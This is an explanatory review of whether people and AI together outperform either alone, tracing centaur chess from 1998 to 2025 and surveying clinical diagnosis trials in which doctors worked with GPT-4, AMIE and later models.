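# Whether human-AI complementarity survives as AI capability grows

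## What does it mean for a person to add value to an AI that outperforms them?

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone. It matters in medicine, law, finance and other fields where an AI proposes an answer and a person decides what to do with it. Such a team is called a *centaur*, a term from chess, where for some years a person working with a chess program could beat both unaided people and unaided programs. The alternative is *automation*, in which the AI does the task without a person taking part in individual cases.

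People start to doubt that a person adds value to an AI once it outperforms them, and by late 2026 AI was doing so on a wide range of tasks. Jack Clark reported in a newsletter that a system the start-up Physical Superintelligence built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search the research literature, screen 15,495 records and extract the results of 420 papers, with minimal human involvement. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related tasks that AI models still often get wrong, and a common reason for dropping a candidate was that models scored almost perfectly on it.

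### Three baselines

Suppose an insurance assessor must approve or refuse 100 claims. Working alone, the assessor gets 70 right and an AI gets 85 right. When the AI suggests a ruling and the assessor decides, they get 80 right. These three scores are the baselines.

The assessor makes ten more correct rulings with the AI than without it. This is *augmentation*, which means that a person does better with AI than alone. *Complementarity* is stricter, because it requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. This team doesn't achieve it, since the AI alone would have made five more correct rulings than the team did. If H, A and T are the accuracy of the human, the AI and the team, augmentation means T > H and complementarity means T > max(H, A).

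*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls these two ideas human augmentation and human-AI synergy. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) calls the stricter one complementary team performance.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims (invented) | 70% | 85% | 80% | yes | no |
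| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | yes | no |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | yes | yes |

The hotel and bird figures come from a single set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in their 2024 review. Both tasks used the same participant pool, the same interface and an equally accurate AI, but people working alone were better than the AI on one task and worse on the other. The review's hypothesized explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

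A study that measures only augmentation can make a team look successful when the AI would have done better alone. Such studies are the norm. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis came with a score for the AI alone. On average, AI raised people's performance by about half a standard deviation, but teams scored about a third of a standard deviation below the better partner. Augmentation is still the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because using the AI alone is not an option.

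The person-alone baseline can also change. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives an example in which people's assisted performance drops from 90 to 85 while their unaided performance drops from 80 to 70. The AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15, even though people perform worse both with and without it. If the AI alone scores a steady 75, assisted performance stays 10 points above the better of the person and the AI working alone. A widening gap between assisted and unaided performance may therefore reflect *deskilling*, the loss of a person's own ability through relying on AI.

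Complementarity has its own limitations. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that a human and an AI that both perform poorly can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. They add that nobody can measure it until the correct answers are known, which is too late to help with the decision at hand.

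### An average leaves exceptions

An AI that gets more claims right in total than a person may still get some wrong that the person would get right. The assessor alone gets 70 of the 100 claims right and the AI gets 85, but these totals don't determine how many of the AI's 15 errors the assessor would have judged correctly. It could be all of them or none. If it is ten, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 95 claims right, ten more than the AI.

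Shi and colleagues measured this on 3,957 questions, using answers from 416 people. The human answer to each question, decided by a vote among three raters, was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model was right on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%, the model's 65.3% plus the 12.7% that only the people got right.

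Even when an AI is much more accurate than people overall, people still get some questions right that it gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The model's accuracy was 68.9% and the participants' was 49.9%, but on 8.9% of the questions the participants were right and the model was wrong. On one set of 60 questions about detecting deception, the participants got one more right than the model did.

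The 12.7% figure is not an estimate for AI work in general, because Shi and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which models scored below 70%. It is also an upper limit, and the methods they tried gained nothing on average. Xu and colleagues' best simple method for choosing between the human and AI answers gained 0.4 points over the AI alone.

Hemmer and colleagues give two reasons why a person can be right where a stronger AI is wrong. The two can have different information, as when a radiologist can talk to the patient but an AI that reads X-rays has only the image. They also have different capabilities, meaning that they process the same information differently and so make mistakes on different cases. A person who knew nothing that the AI lacked, and who reasoned the same way but less reliably, would have little to offer.

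### Overrides and the human in the loop

In a centaur, the person makes use of such cases through an *override*, replacing the AI's answer with their own. Suppose the assessor overrides 13 of the AI's rulings, correcting four that were wrong and spoiling nine that were right. That gives 85 + 4 − 9 = 80, the team score from before.

In 11 cases the assessor accepted a wrong answer from the AI, which is called *overreliance*, and in nine cases the assessor rejected a correct one, which is called *underreliance*. Telling the assessor to trust the AI more would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, so general advice about trust is of limited use. The assessor needs a way to tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

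*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post from the ACS research group, argues that adding a person to an AI system can make it worse. If the human's advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, and nobody can reliably identify the other 0.1%, using the advice at all lowers performance. Some people argue that this can't happen because the person can always defer to the AI, but according to the post, that holds only in a very idealised case. A person who always defers adds the cost of a salary without improving accuracy.

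Many organisations require a *human in the loop*, a person who must act or approve before an AI's output takes effect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), stress that this is one model of oversight, and an extreme one. People can also audit a system from time to time, or monitor it and step in when it behaves abnormally. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in most settings case-by-case approval will either become rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe competitor.

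### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that people still matter may mean that they improve accuracy, that they are worth the time and money they take, that they will keep their jobs, or that they should keep authority. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

A human-AI team can be more accurate than the AI alone without being worth the extra cost. Suppose the assessor improves and the team now gets 86 claims right, one more than the AI. This counts as complementarity, but if the assessor spends twenty minutes on each claim, the insurer has paid for 33 hours of work to get one more correct ruling. Ferrario and colleagues criticise the standard definition because it counts any gain, however small, regardless of what it took to achieve. The stage-by-stage account in *Cyborg Periods* suggests a stricter test, which is whether moving the last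 dollar of a $1,000 project budget from computing to human labour would improve the result.

A trial can also show that AI reduces human workload without testing for complementarity. In a mammography trial that Heydari describes, an AI helped determine whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. Compared with two radiologists working without AI, this cut the reading workload by 44.3% with a similar rate of cancer detection. That result is very useful for a hospital, but the trial had no AI-only arm, so it could not show whether the remaining human readings improved on what the AI would have found alone.

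Whether people keep their jobs is a separate question from whether they improve on the AI's performance. Fortune (2025) repeats a popular saying that AI will not take your job but a human using AI will. This claim about employment rests on an assumption about performance, that a human with an AI outperforms the AI alone. Even if that is true, one assessor with an AI may handle the claims that used to occupy three, and the other two would lose their jobs. Jobs can also remain after people lose any advantage in accuracy, because the law may require a qualified person's signature, and audiences still pay to watch chess players whom a program on a phone would beat.

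Authority over a decision need not depend on skill. A patient may refuse a treatment that a better-informed system recommends, regardless of the patient's medical skill. Conversely, a nurse who enters a symptom that the AI had no other way of learning improves the diagnosis without having any say in it. Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, expects fundamental value judgements to stay with people because they have no factual answer. A reader, Keith Douglas, asked in reply what happens when someone claims that a system is better at ethical or political matters. Evidence that a machine is more skilled would undermine people's authority if they hold it because of their skill, but not if they hold it because the decision is theirs to make.

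### A passing stage, or a contribution that moves

One thesis is that complementarity is temporary in every domain that AI comes to master. *Cyborg Periods* describes a sequence in which people first outperform AI, then human-AI teams outperform either alone, and finally AI outperforms people and the human contribution becomes "negligible to negative". The post allows that some domains may never reach the last period and that others may skip the middle one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the idea to programming in February 2026. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he cited chess as the precedent and said that software engineers are in a centaur phase that may be "very brief".

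*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the thesis mathematically, in a model with two thresholds of AI capability. Above the first, the AI's advice helps the person more than their misuse of it hurts them. Above the second, the AI gets better results without the person. Complementarity exists only between the two, so it requires the first threshold to be lower than the second. This range narrows with greater *information overlap*, the share of the AI's information about a case that the person already has.

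The opposing thesis is that the human contribution shifts rather than vanishes. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. They compare AI with factory automation, which moved workers from manual labour to running and monitoring machines, and they predict that a growing share of work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They also make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

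Narayanan has since conceded more. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes an interview in which Narayanan expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely. People would keep the "interstitial" work between those tasks, such as figuring out what to do next, because unknown unknowns make it unwise to hand that over. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, likewise want people to move towards specification, verification and oversight. They admit that this shift appears in experiments but so far barely in labour-market data. Their list of lasting human advantages is less well supported, because it relies on tests from 2023 to 2025 and, as they acknowledge, those advantages have been shrinking.

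The two camps now nearly agree about fixed, well-defined tasks, but they disagree about whether AI will also master specifying, checking and directing. If it does, each of these tasks will have its own centaur phase, and each phase will end. Nielsen (2025), in *When Humans Add Negative Value*, partly agrees with both camps, arguing that people should leave analytical work to AI and move up to strategy, but that the scope for human involvement will probably keep shrinking. Even *Cyborg Periods* accepts that people who tell a well-aligned AI what they want remain a valuable part of the system after it has overtaken them at everything else, though the post leaves open whether this still counts as a team.

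## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

Chess has the longest record of people working with an AI that came to outplay them. Both sides of the complementarity debate cite it, and Amodei took it as the precedent for a brief centaur phase in programming.

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess, in which both players may consult a computer during the game. He played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and it ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he later wrote that using computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match couldn't show whether either team was better than a computer alone, because no computer played alone.

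### The freestyle tournaments, 2005–2008

In eight online freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, entrants could use any help they liked. Human-computer teams, known as centaurs, could therefore be compared with *engines*, or chess programs, that played without human intervention. Most of the tournaments had a large qualifying event followed by a final among the best eight or ten entrants.

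Shortly before the last rounds of the 2005 tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, then won the event. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers and four engines, and in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster who had computers and a strong human partner. Unaided machines did badly. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two versions of Hydra, which ran on special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated in the main section.

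In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov concluded from this result that a weak player with a machine and a good process is better than a strong computer alone, and better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*.

### Did centaurs win every early event?

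*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) repeats a common claim that a centaur, or human-computer team, consistently won these tournaments. Reports by Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in them, don't fully support this claim.

The second tournament, in early 2006, had 146 entrants. Nearly 100 were centaurs, and only 24 let an engine play every game. One of those 24 won the qualifying event with 7.5 points out of 8. Nickel's *Freestyle tournament* (2006) reports that its owner, Vigi Varkey, was a programmer unknown in the chess world who ran the engine Rybka on an ordinary Pentium. Only two of about thirty titled players qualified for the final, which Hydra won, playing as Zor_champ. Nickel's preview counts Hydra among the engines. Nickel's later *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion* (2006) lists it separately from the "stand-alone" engines, so its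 operators may sometimes have stepped in.

Each side had 45 minutes plus five seconds per move in that tournament, and Nickel suspected that the fast pace had helped the engines. For the third tournament, the organisers raised the limit to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move to give people more time to analyse. About 30 engines entered without human partners, and none reached the final. The centaurs' lead therefore depended partly on the time limit.

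Centaurs won the next four finals, but engines stayed close. In the fourth, two of the ten finalists were engines playing without human help. One of them, Nebula, lost its last game, and a win would have tied it for first. Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, called the centaurs' dominance clear but lucky. Two entrants qualified for the fifth final with engines alone, and both switched to centaur play for the final. Nickel (2007), in *Freestyle Chess*, took this to mean that they feared the centaurs' special preparation. In the sixth tournament, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control won the qualifying event on its own, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), but it came sixth in the final.

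| Event | Winner | How the winner played | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st freestyle, 2005 | ZackS (Cramton and Stephen) | centaur | – |
| 2nd, 2006, qualifier | Vvarkey | engine alone | 37% |
| 2nd, 2006, final | Zor_champ (Hydra) | engine, perhaps with some human help | 54% |
| 3rd, 2006, final | Rajlich team | centaur | 75% |
| 4th, 2006, final | Xakru | centaur | 60% |
| 5th, 2007, final | Flying Saucers | centaur | 67% |
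| 6th, 2007, qualifier | Mission Control | engine alone | – |
| 6th, 2007, final | Rajlich team | centaur | 62% |

The draw rates for the third and sixth finals come from Nickel's *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (2006) and Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The 2007 report also gives a rating list covering 2,445 freestyle games. Vvarkey tops the list at 2754, just above the Rajlich team, but had played only 15 games, compared with the Rajlich team's 62.

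Centaurs were probably stronger than engines playing alone in these years. But a centaur and an engine in the same event usually had different hardware and opening preparation, so the results don't isolate what the person added. In the sixth final, one entrant who tied for second had played only two of nine games as a centaur.

### The lead shrinks, 2014–2017

The 2014 Freestyle Battle allowed a more direct comparison between centaurs, or human-computer teams, and engines playing alone. Thirty invited players were to play each other once, choosing before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Anson Williams, a veteran centaur player who had won the seventh freestyle tournament, led on tie-break. About 67% of games were draws.

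By then centaurs had played engines 96 times, winning 24 games, drawing 59 and losing 13, according to *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). They scored 56% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo rating points. If the two sides were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 24 wins to 13 would occur about one time in ten. Centaurs also played White, which moves first, slightly more often than Black. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of games as each color they would have scored just over 54%. Against a private engine that ran on especially powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22.

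In 2017 the same chess server, InfinityChess, held a larger tournament called the Ultimate Challenge. A participant called Ozymandias put the draw rate at 89% part-way through, in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, and later posted everyone's results after 20 rounds. Two engine entrants, Zor and Soloman, shared the top score of 11.5, and three centaurs had 11, a difference too small to mean much. Overall, centaurs scored 209.5 points in 425 appearances, three points short of an even score.

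That shortfall came from a few weak entrants. Three accounts together scored 6.5 points below even in their centaur games, and without those games centaurs would have been slightly ahead. Two of those accounts also did badly when they let an engine play on its own, which suggests poor equipment or preparation was at least part of the cause.

### Correspondence chess

If people can still improve on engines anywhere in chess, it should be in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and the international federation, the ICCF, allows engines.

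Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, which finished in October 2022. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) compares his result with earlier ones. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses, and Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. In the 32nd championship, a margin of two was enough, and one of Edwards's wins came from a clerical error. When he ran his old games through modern engines, he found serious mistakes in almost all of them.

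Nobody in that final except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. Alex Relyea, a contributor to the thread, cited another event with 54 draws and one decisive game, which a player lost by giving away a piece in a roughly equal position. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reported that by November 2025 around 98% of games in many tournaments were draws.

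The article announced a test of a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, that scores some draws differently from others. A win is scored 5–0. A draw is scored 3–1 if one side finishes with more material and 2–2 if neither does. Thirteen titled correspondence players were to play 78 games under these rules, starting on 15 November 2025.

### What the person did, and how engines took it over

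Centaurs did much of their work before the game, studying their opponents and preparing opening moves that would lead an engine into positions it handled badly. In the sixth final, the team Flyingfatman steered Mission Control into a sharp line and then played a fairly new move that was missing from the engine's opening book. The engine kept playing fast when it should have stopped to calculate. Three moves later, the centaur began an attack that relied on a sacrifice too far ahead for the engine to find, and Mission Control soon resigned.

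Openings were still the centaurs' main asset in 2014, when 20 of their 24 wins over engines came with White. Nickel found that their advantage almost vanished if they gained nothing from the opening. Automated preparation then caught up. Thomas Zipproth, who used engines to calculate the lines in his opening book Cerebellum, wrote in the 2017 forum thread *$20,000 ICUC* that for about 18 months he had found hardly any opening problem that more calculation couldn't solve. The exceptions were very closed positions, fortresses (in which the weaker side can't be broken down) and some endgames. Edwards notes that players can now look up an evaluation of every opening move in a public database.

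People also chose between engines. In 2014 a typical centaur might use Stockfish for depth of calculation, Houdini for positional judgement and Komodo for endgames, and compare their suggestions. Dagh Nielsen, who won the fifth freestyle tournament alone with his computers, preferred to know one engine well. He thought the key was to learn which moves it neglected and which positions it misjudged, and correct for them. The insurance assessor needs a similar skill to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Nielsen's skill becomes less valuable as the engines' faults become rarer.

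A third job was to direct the search. Nielsen ran one copy of Rybka that followed the best line as deeply as possible and a second that compared two to four alternatives, to see whether a move was forced. He then decided which positions deserved more time.

A 2014 game shows how human direction of chess engines could help and how it could fail. Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check, but several engines rated the resulting position as a draw. Günes trusted them, played another move and drew. His opponent had seen the winning move in Komodo's analysis. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, while Stockfish found it in three. When a person entered the first few moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute, so human direction saved only a couple of minutes with that engine.

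The last human advantage was planning beyond an engine's *horizon*, the number of moves ahead that it can search. Edwards gives examples from his own games. Against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, he departed from a published line that engines favoured because it kept an extra pawn. He had worked out that the line led to a drawn endgame and that a different rook move led to a winning one. In 2017, against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov, he played a bishop move that seemed at first to lose a piece. Its strength became clear only several moves later, after another bishop sacrifice. He says the idea came from a human and a computer confirmed it.

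His third example is his draw against Sergey Osipov in the world championship final. Edwards planned to force one of Osipov's pawns forward step by step while the other pawns stayed locked, and then attack on the other side of the board. By his account, it took 37 moves to get the pawn to the square before the ones he needed. He believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules, so he gave up the plan.

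Edwards blames the change on engines that use neural networks, which became widely available around the time of that final. Older engines searched ahead and scored the resulting positions with rules that people had largely written. A neural network trained on millions of games can recognise that a kind of position tends to win, even when the win is too far away to calculate. Edwards suggests that people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring within a fixed pawn structure, as in the Osipov game.

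### Do people now do harm, nothing, or a little good?

The pseudonymous researcher Gwern thinks the optimistic lesson Kasparov and Cowen drew from chess was irresponsible. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes him as saying that the era of centaurs, or human-computer teams, "lasted barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in Go. He argues that engines were always going to keep improving until the human partner became a net liability.

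His dates are roughly right if the era began with the freestyle tournaments. Centaurs were still slightly ahead of engines in 2014 and about level with them in 2017. Counting from Kasparov's 1998 match, the era lasted 16 to 19 years. In correspondence chess, players could win through their own ideas until neural engines arrived. Kasparov's rule about process has held up less well. It was based largely on one tournament, and nine months later an engine playing alone finished ahead of nearly 100 centaurs.

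Whether people became a liability is harder to settle. A centaur can always play the engine's move, which takes only a mouse click and a little time on the clock, but mistakes in entering moves have lost games. An entrant in the third freestyle final, Campolungo, turned an equal position into a losing one by releasing a piece on the wrong square, and made a similar slip three rounds later. Zipproth warned in 2017 that because so many games were drawn, slips and lost connections could decide a tournament. Engines playing alone can also think without interruption during their opponents' turns. These disadvantages of centaurs come from operating the computer under time pressure, and they mostly disappear when players have days for each move.

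People could also weaken a team by overriding the engine's good moves. The 2017 results don't show this, since the centaurs' overall deficit disappears when a few weak accounts are excluded. Participants still thought that a person helped. In the *$20,000 ICUC* thread, Jef Kaan, a correspondence player who had taken part, said that Stockfish still had positional flaws and that he could look at other engines and pick an attacking move at a critical point. Ozymandias agreed that a centaur plays better than an engine but called the difference negligible, and "more a question of style than one of strength". Players who enjoy choosing their own moves have a reason to believe that they help, but this possible bias is only weak evidence that they do harm.

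Another possibility is that people add nothing because the engine's results have no room to improve. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Once an engine makes almost no mistakes that an opponent can exploit, even a perfect partner can't improve its results. The rise in draws fits this explanation well. If it is right, the centaur's advantage ended partly because chess limits how good results can get, and only partly because engines became better than people at judging moves.

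Or people may still add a little, but the draws hide it. If 98% of games are draws, a centaur that won every decisive game would still score only 51%. Ruling out luck at the usual statistical threshold would take six wins without a loss, or about 300 games. Edwards's plan against Osipov may be an example of a hidden contribution. If his analysis is right, he found a way to make progress that the engines of the time could not find, but the game was still a draw.

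Tournament results can't separate these last two explanations. Rutar's scoring would reveal small advantages that ordinary scoring hides, but all 13 entrants in the test are titled human players, so the test can't show whether an engine alone would have gained the same advantages. Starting games from difficult openings such as the King's Gambit, as Zipproth suggests, would produce more decisive results. A proper test would use such openings in many games between an engine and a person using the same engine, on the same hardware. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) maps 84 recent chess studies and finds human-AI collaboration among the less explored topics.

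The claim that careful human partners make an engine worse is the least convincing of the three on current evidence. Any benefit they bring is too small to see in the results.

### Simulated teams

Suitable games were scarce, so Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated the human player. They used Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to play as people do, at the level of a strong club player. It predicts the human move more than half the time. They paired Maia with Leela, a network trained only by playing against itself, and the team played against Stockfish. The team played any move both networks suggested, and a "manager" chose between their suggestions when they differed.

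The experiment compared several managers over 1,000 games each, with each manager playing both colours from 500 opening positions. A win counted as one point and a draw as half. In the first round of tests, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, chess expert as manager, shallow search | 0.48 |
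| Team, chess expert as manager, best result | 0.50 |
| Team, trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team, all-seeing manager | 0.80 |

The chess expert was a newer version of Stockfish, which picked whichever of the two suggested moves it rated higher. Giving it much deeper search barely helped the team, even though at its deepest setting it would have scored 0.94 playing by itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein explain that an expert evaluates a move as if it will play the rest of the game itself, so it may pick a promising but difficult move that its weaker teammates can't follow up.

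The trained manager was a neural network that learned from the results of games which partner to choose in which positions. Its input included the board but not the suggested moves. Without being taught the rules of chess, it learned to give more weight to pieces under attack than to others. Shoresh and Loewenstein found no sign that it was predicting its partners' moves. It seems to have learned when each partner was reliable, which is what Nielsen tried to do with Rybka. A basic linear model trained on features such as the number of pieces and legal moves did not learn this, and ended up choosing the same partner every time.

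The all-seeing manager simulated how each suggestion would turn out against the actual opponent and chose the better one. Its results give an estimate of how much a team could gain if it always knew whose suggestion to follow.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with progressively stronger networks in three steps and strengthened the opponent to match. At the first step, the expert and the trained manager both still beat Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the trained manager. At the next two steps, neither beat Leela alone. The all-seeing manager still made substantial gains, though it rarely took Maia's advice. The other managers couldn't identify the few decisions that mattered a great deal.

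This is good evidence that complementarity can disappear while the weaker partner still has useful moves to suggest. It is weaker evidence about how much people could add to a modern engine. Leela played without searching ahead, so even its strongest version here was far below a full engine. The all-seeing manager also used knowledge of how the opponent would reply, which no real player has. Because every team paired Maia with Leela, some of the gain may come from having two suggestions to choose from, which a second engine could also provide.

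Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch compared how the same human players performed in ordinary tournaments and as centaurs in freestyle events. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein's summary, performance in one didn't correspond to performance in the other, so a good centaur didn't need to be a top player. Krakowski and his colleagues concluded that centaurs need different skills, and speculated that these might include data analysis and configuring the machine. The 2005 result fits this, and so does the career of Williams, who had no rating in ordinary chess. But the Rajlich team, which won twice, included two international masters and, the first time, a grandmaster. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager also learned some chess to do its job, and they doubt that a person with no knowledge of the game would make a successful centaur.

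### How far the lesson carries

Someone on LessWrong objected to Gwern that chess, a game with limited options and full information, is weak evidence about the whole range of human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen then shouldn't have generalised from chess either, when they liked the result. This reply is fair to both sides, but it doesn't answer the objection.

A chess engine has the same information about a position as its human partner, so the person can help only by reasoning differently about it. Chess therefore tests only one of Hemmer and colleagues' two sources of complementarity. It shows that a person's advantage in reasoning can last for years after the machine becomes stronger overall, and then shrink until nobody can measure it. It can't show what happens when the person knows something about the case that the AI doesn't.

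Chess also has a fixed goal, and its results are beyond dispute. An engine can learn from millions of games against itself because the rules determine who won each one, and a centaur never has to decide what winning should mean. Chess also has an unusual ceiling, because two nearly perfect players draw, so a slightly better decision often doesn't change the result. In work without such a ceiling, a small human contribution or error could still change the outcome.

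## What happens when doctors work with an AI that diagnoses better alone?

Unlike a chess player working with an engine, a doctor may know things about a patient that the AI doesn't. Most diagnostic trials remove this advantage by giving the doctor and the AI the same written case.

### The GPT-4 trial

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that much of the later work builds on. In late 2023, 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. About half were attendings, who have finished their training, and the rest were residents. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual medical references. The other half had only the references.

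The cases described real patients' histories, examination findings and test results. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 can't have memorised the answers. For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which doctors had used GPT-4.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the result is consistent with a modest benefit or a small harm. The researchers also ran each case through GPT-4 alone three times. It had a median score of 92% and scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only references. GPT-4 therefore gave these doctors little augmentation at best, and the teams fell well short of complementarity.

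GPT-4's lead could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points, because its score comes from only 18 answers to six cases. The marking scheme also gave 15 of its 19 points for the three diagnoses and the evidence about them, and only four for the final diagnosis and next steps. Part of the lead may come simply from more thorough written answers, since GPT-4 can write out every relevant finding in seconds, while a doctor with an hour for six cases may leave some out.

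Every doctor in the GPT-4 group whose transcript was available had used the model, so failure to use it doesn't explain the result. Goh and colleagues suggested that their carefully refined prompt got better answers from GPT-4 than the doctors' questions did. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct advice that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

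GPT-4 is now several generations old. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the same six cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, and its median score was 97%. Six cases are too few to show that this is better than the 92% GPT-4 scored alone. The difference was clear on five other cases about how to manage a patient, where o1-preview scored 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors without AI.

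### Doctors with the AI's list in front of them

Google researchers had already found a similar shortfall in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann et al., 2023). They tested an early version of AMIE, the company's medical AI, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of 20 internal medicine doctors read each case, and each first wrote a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, without help. One then revised their list using search engines and medical references, while the other could also question the AI.

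A list of up to ten diagnoses counted as correct if it included the true one. Unaided doctors produced a correct list in about a third of cases. Doctors using search did so in 44.4% of cases and doctors using the AI in 51.7%, while the AI alone did so in 59.1%.

The doctors gained a lot from the AI, but they could have gained about seven points more by copying its ten suggestions. They could see scans and tables of test results while the AI had only text, but this advantage didn't make up for what they lost by departing from its list.

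### Training and guided workflows

One objection to Goh and colleagues' trial is that nobody had taught the doctors to use the tool. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. The team then gave a randomly chosen half of the doctors GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. According to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors finished the trial. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%.

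This gain is far larger than the one in the US trial. Training may not fully explain the difference, because these doctors started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. Both groups received the training, so the trial measures the effect of AI access on trained doctors, not the effect of training. GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

LUMS, Qazi's university, reports that doctors outscored the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Any complementarity would have to come from cases like these, but on average the doctors lost more in the other cases than they gained in these.

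Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, changed the workflow instead. They reused Goh and colleagues' cases and marking scheme with 70 US doctors. Their customised GPT-4 compared its own assessment with the doctor's, pointed out where the two differed and criticised both. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, so success depended less on asking good questions.

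Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first and then revised after seeing the AI's opinion raised their score from 75% to 82%. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's. The doctors may have matched the AI or fallen slightly short of it, but there is no sign that they improved on it.

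The objection about training is therefore a good one if the question is whether AI can help doctors. But it doesn't support complementarity, because neither remedy made doctors outperform the AI.

The studies below scored different things, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Doctors and AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 US doctors, early AMIE | 44% (with search) | 52% | 59% |
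| 50 US doctors, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 58 trained doctors in Pakistan, GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
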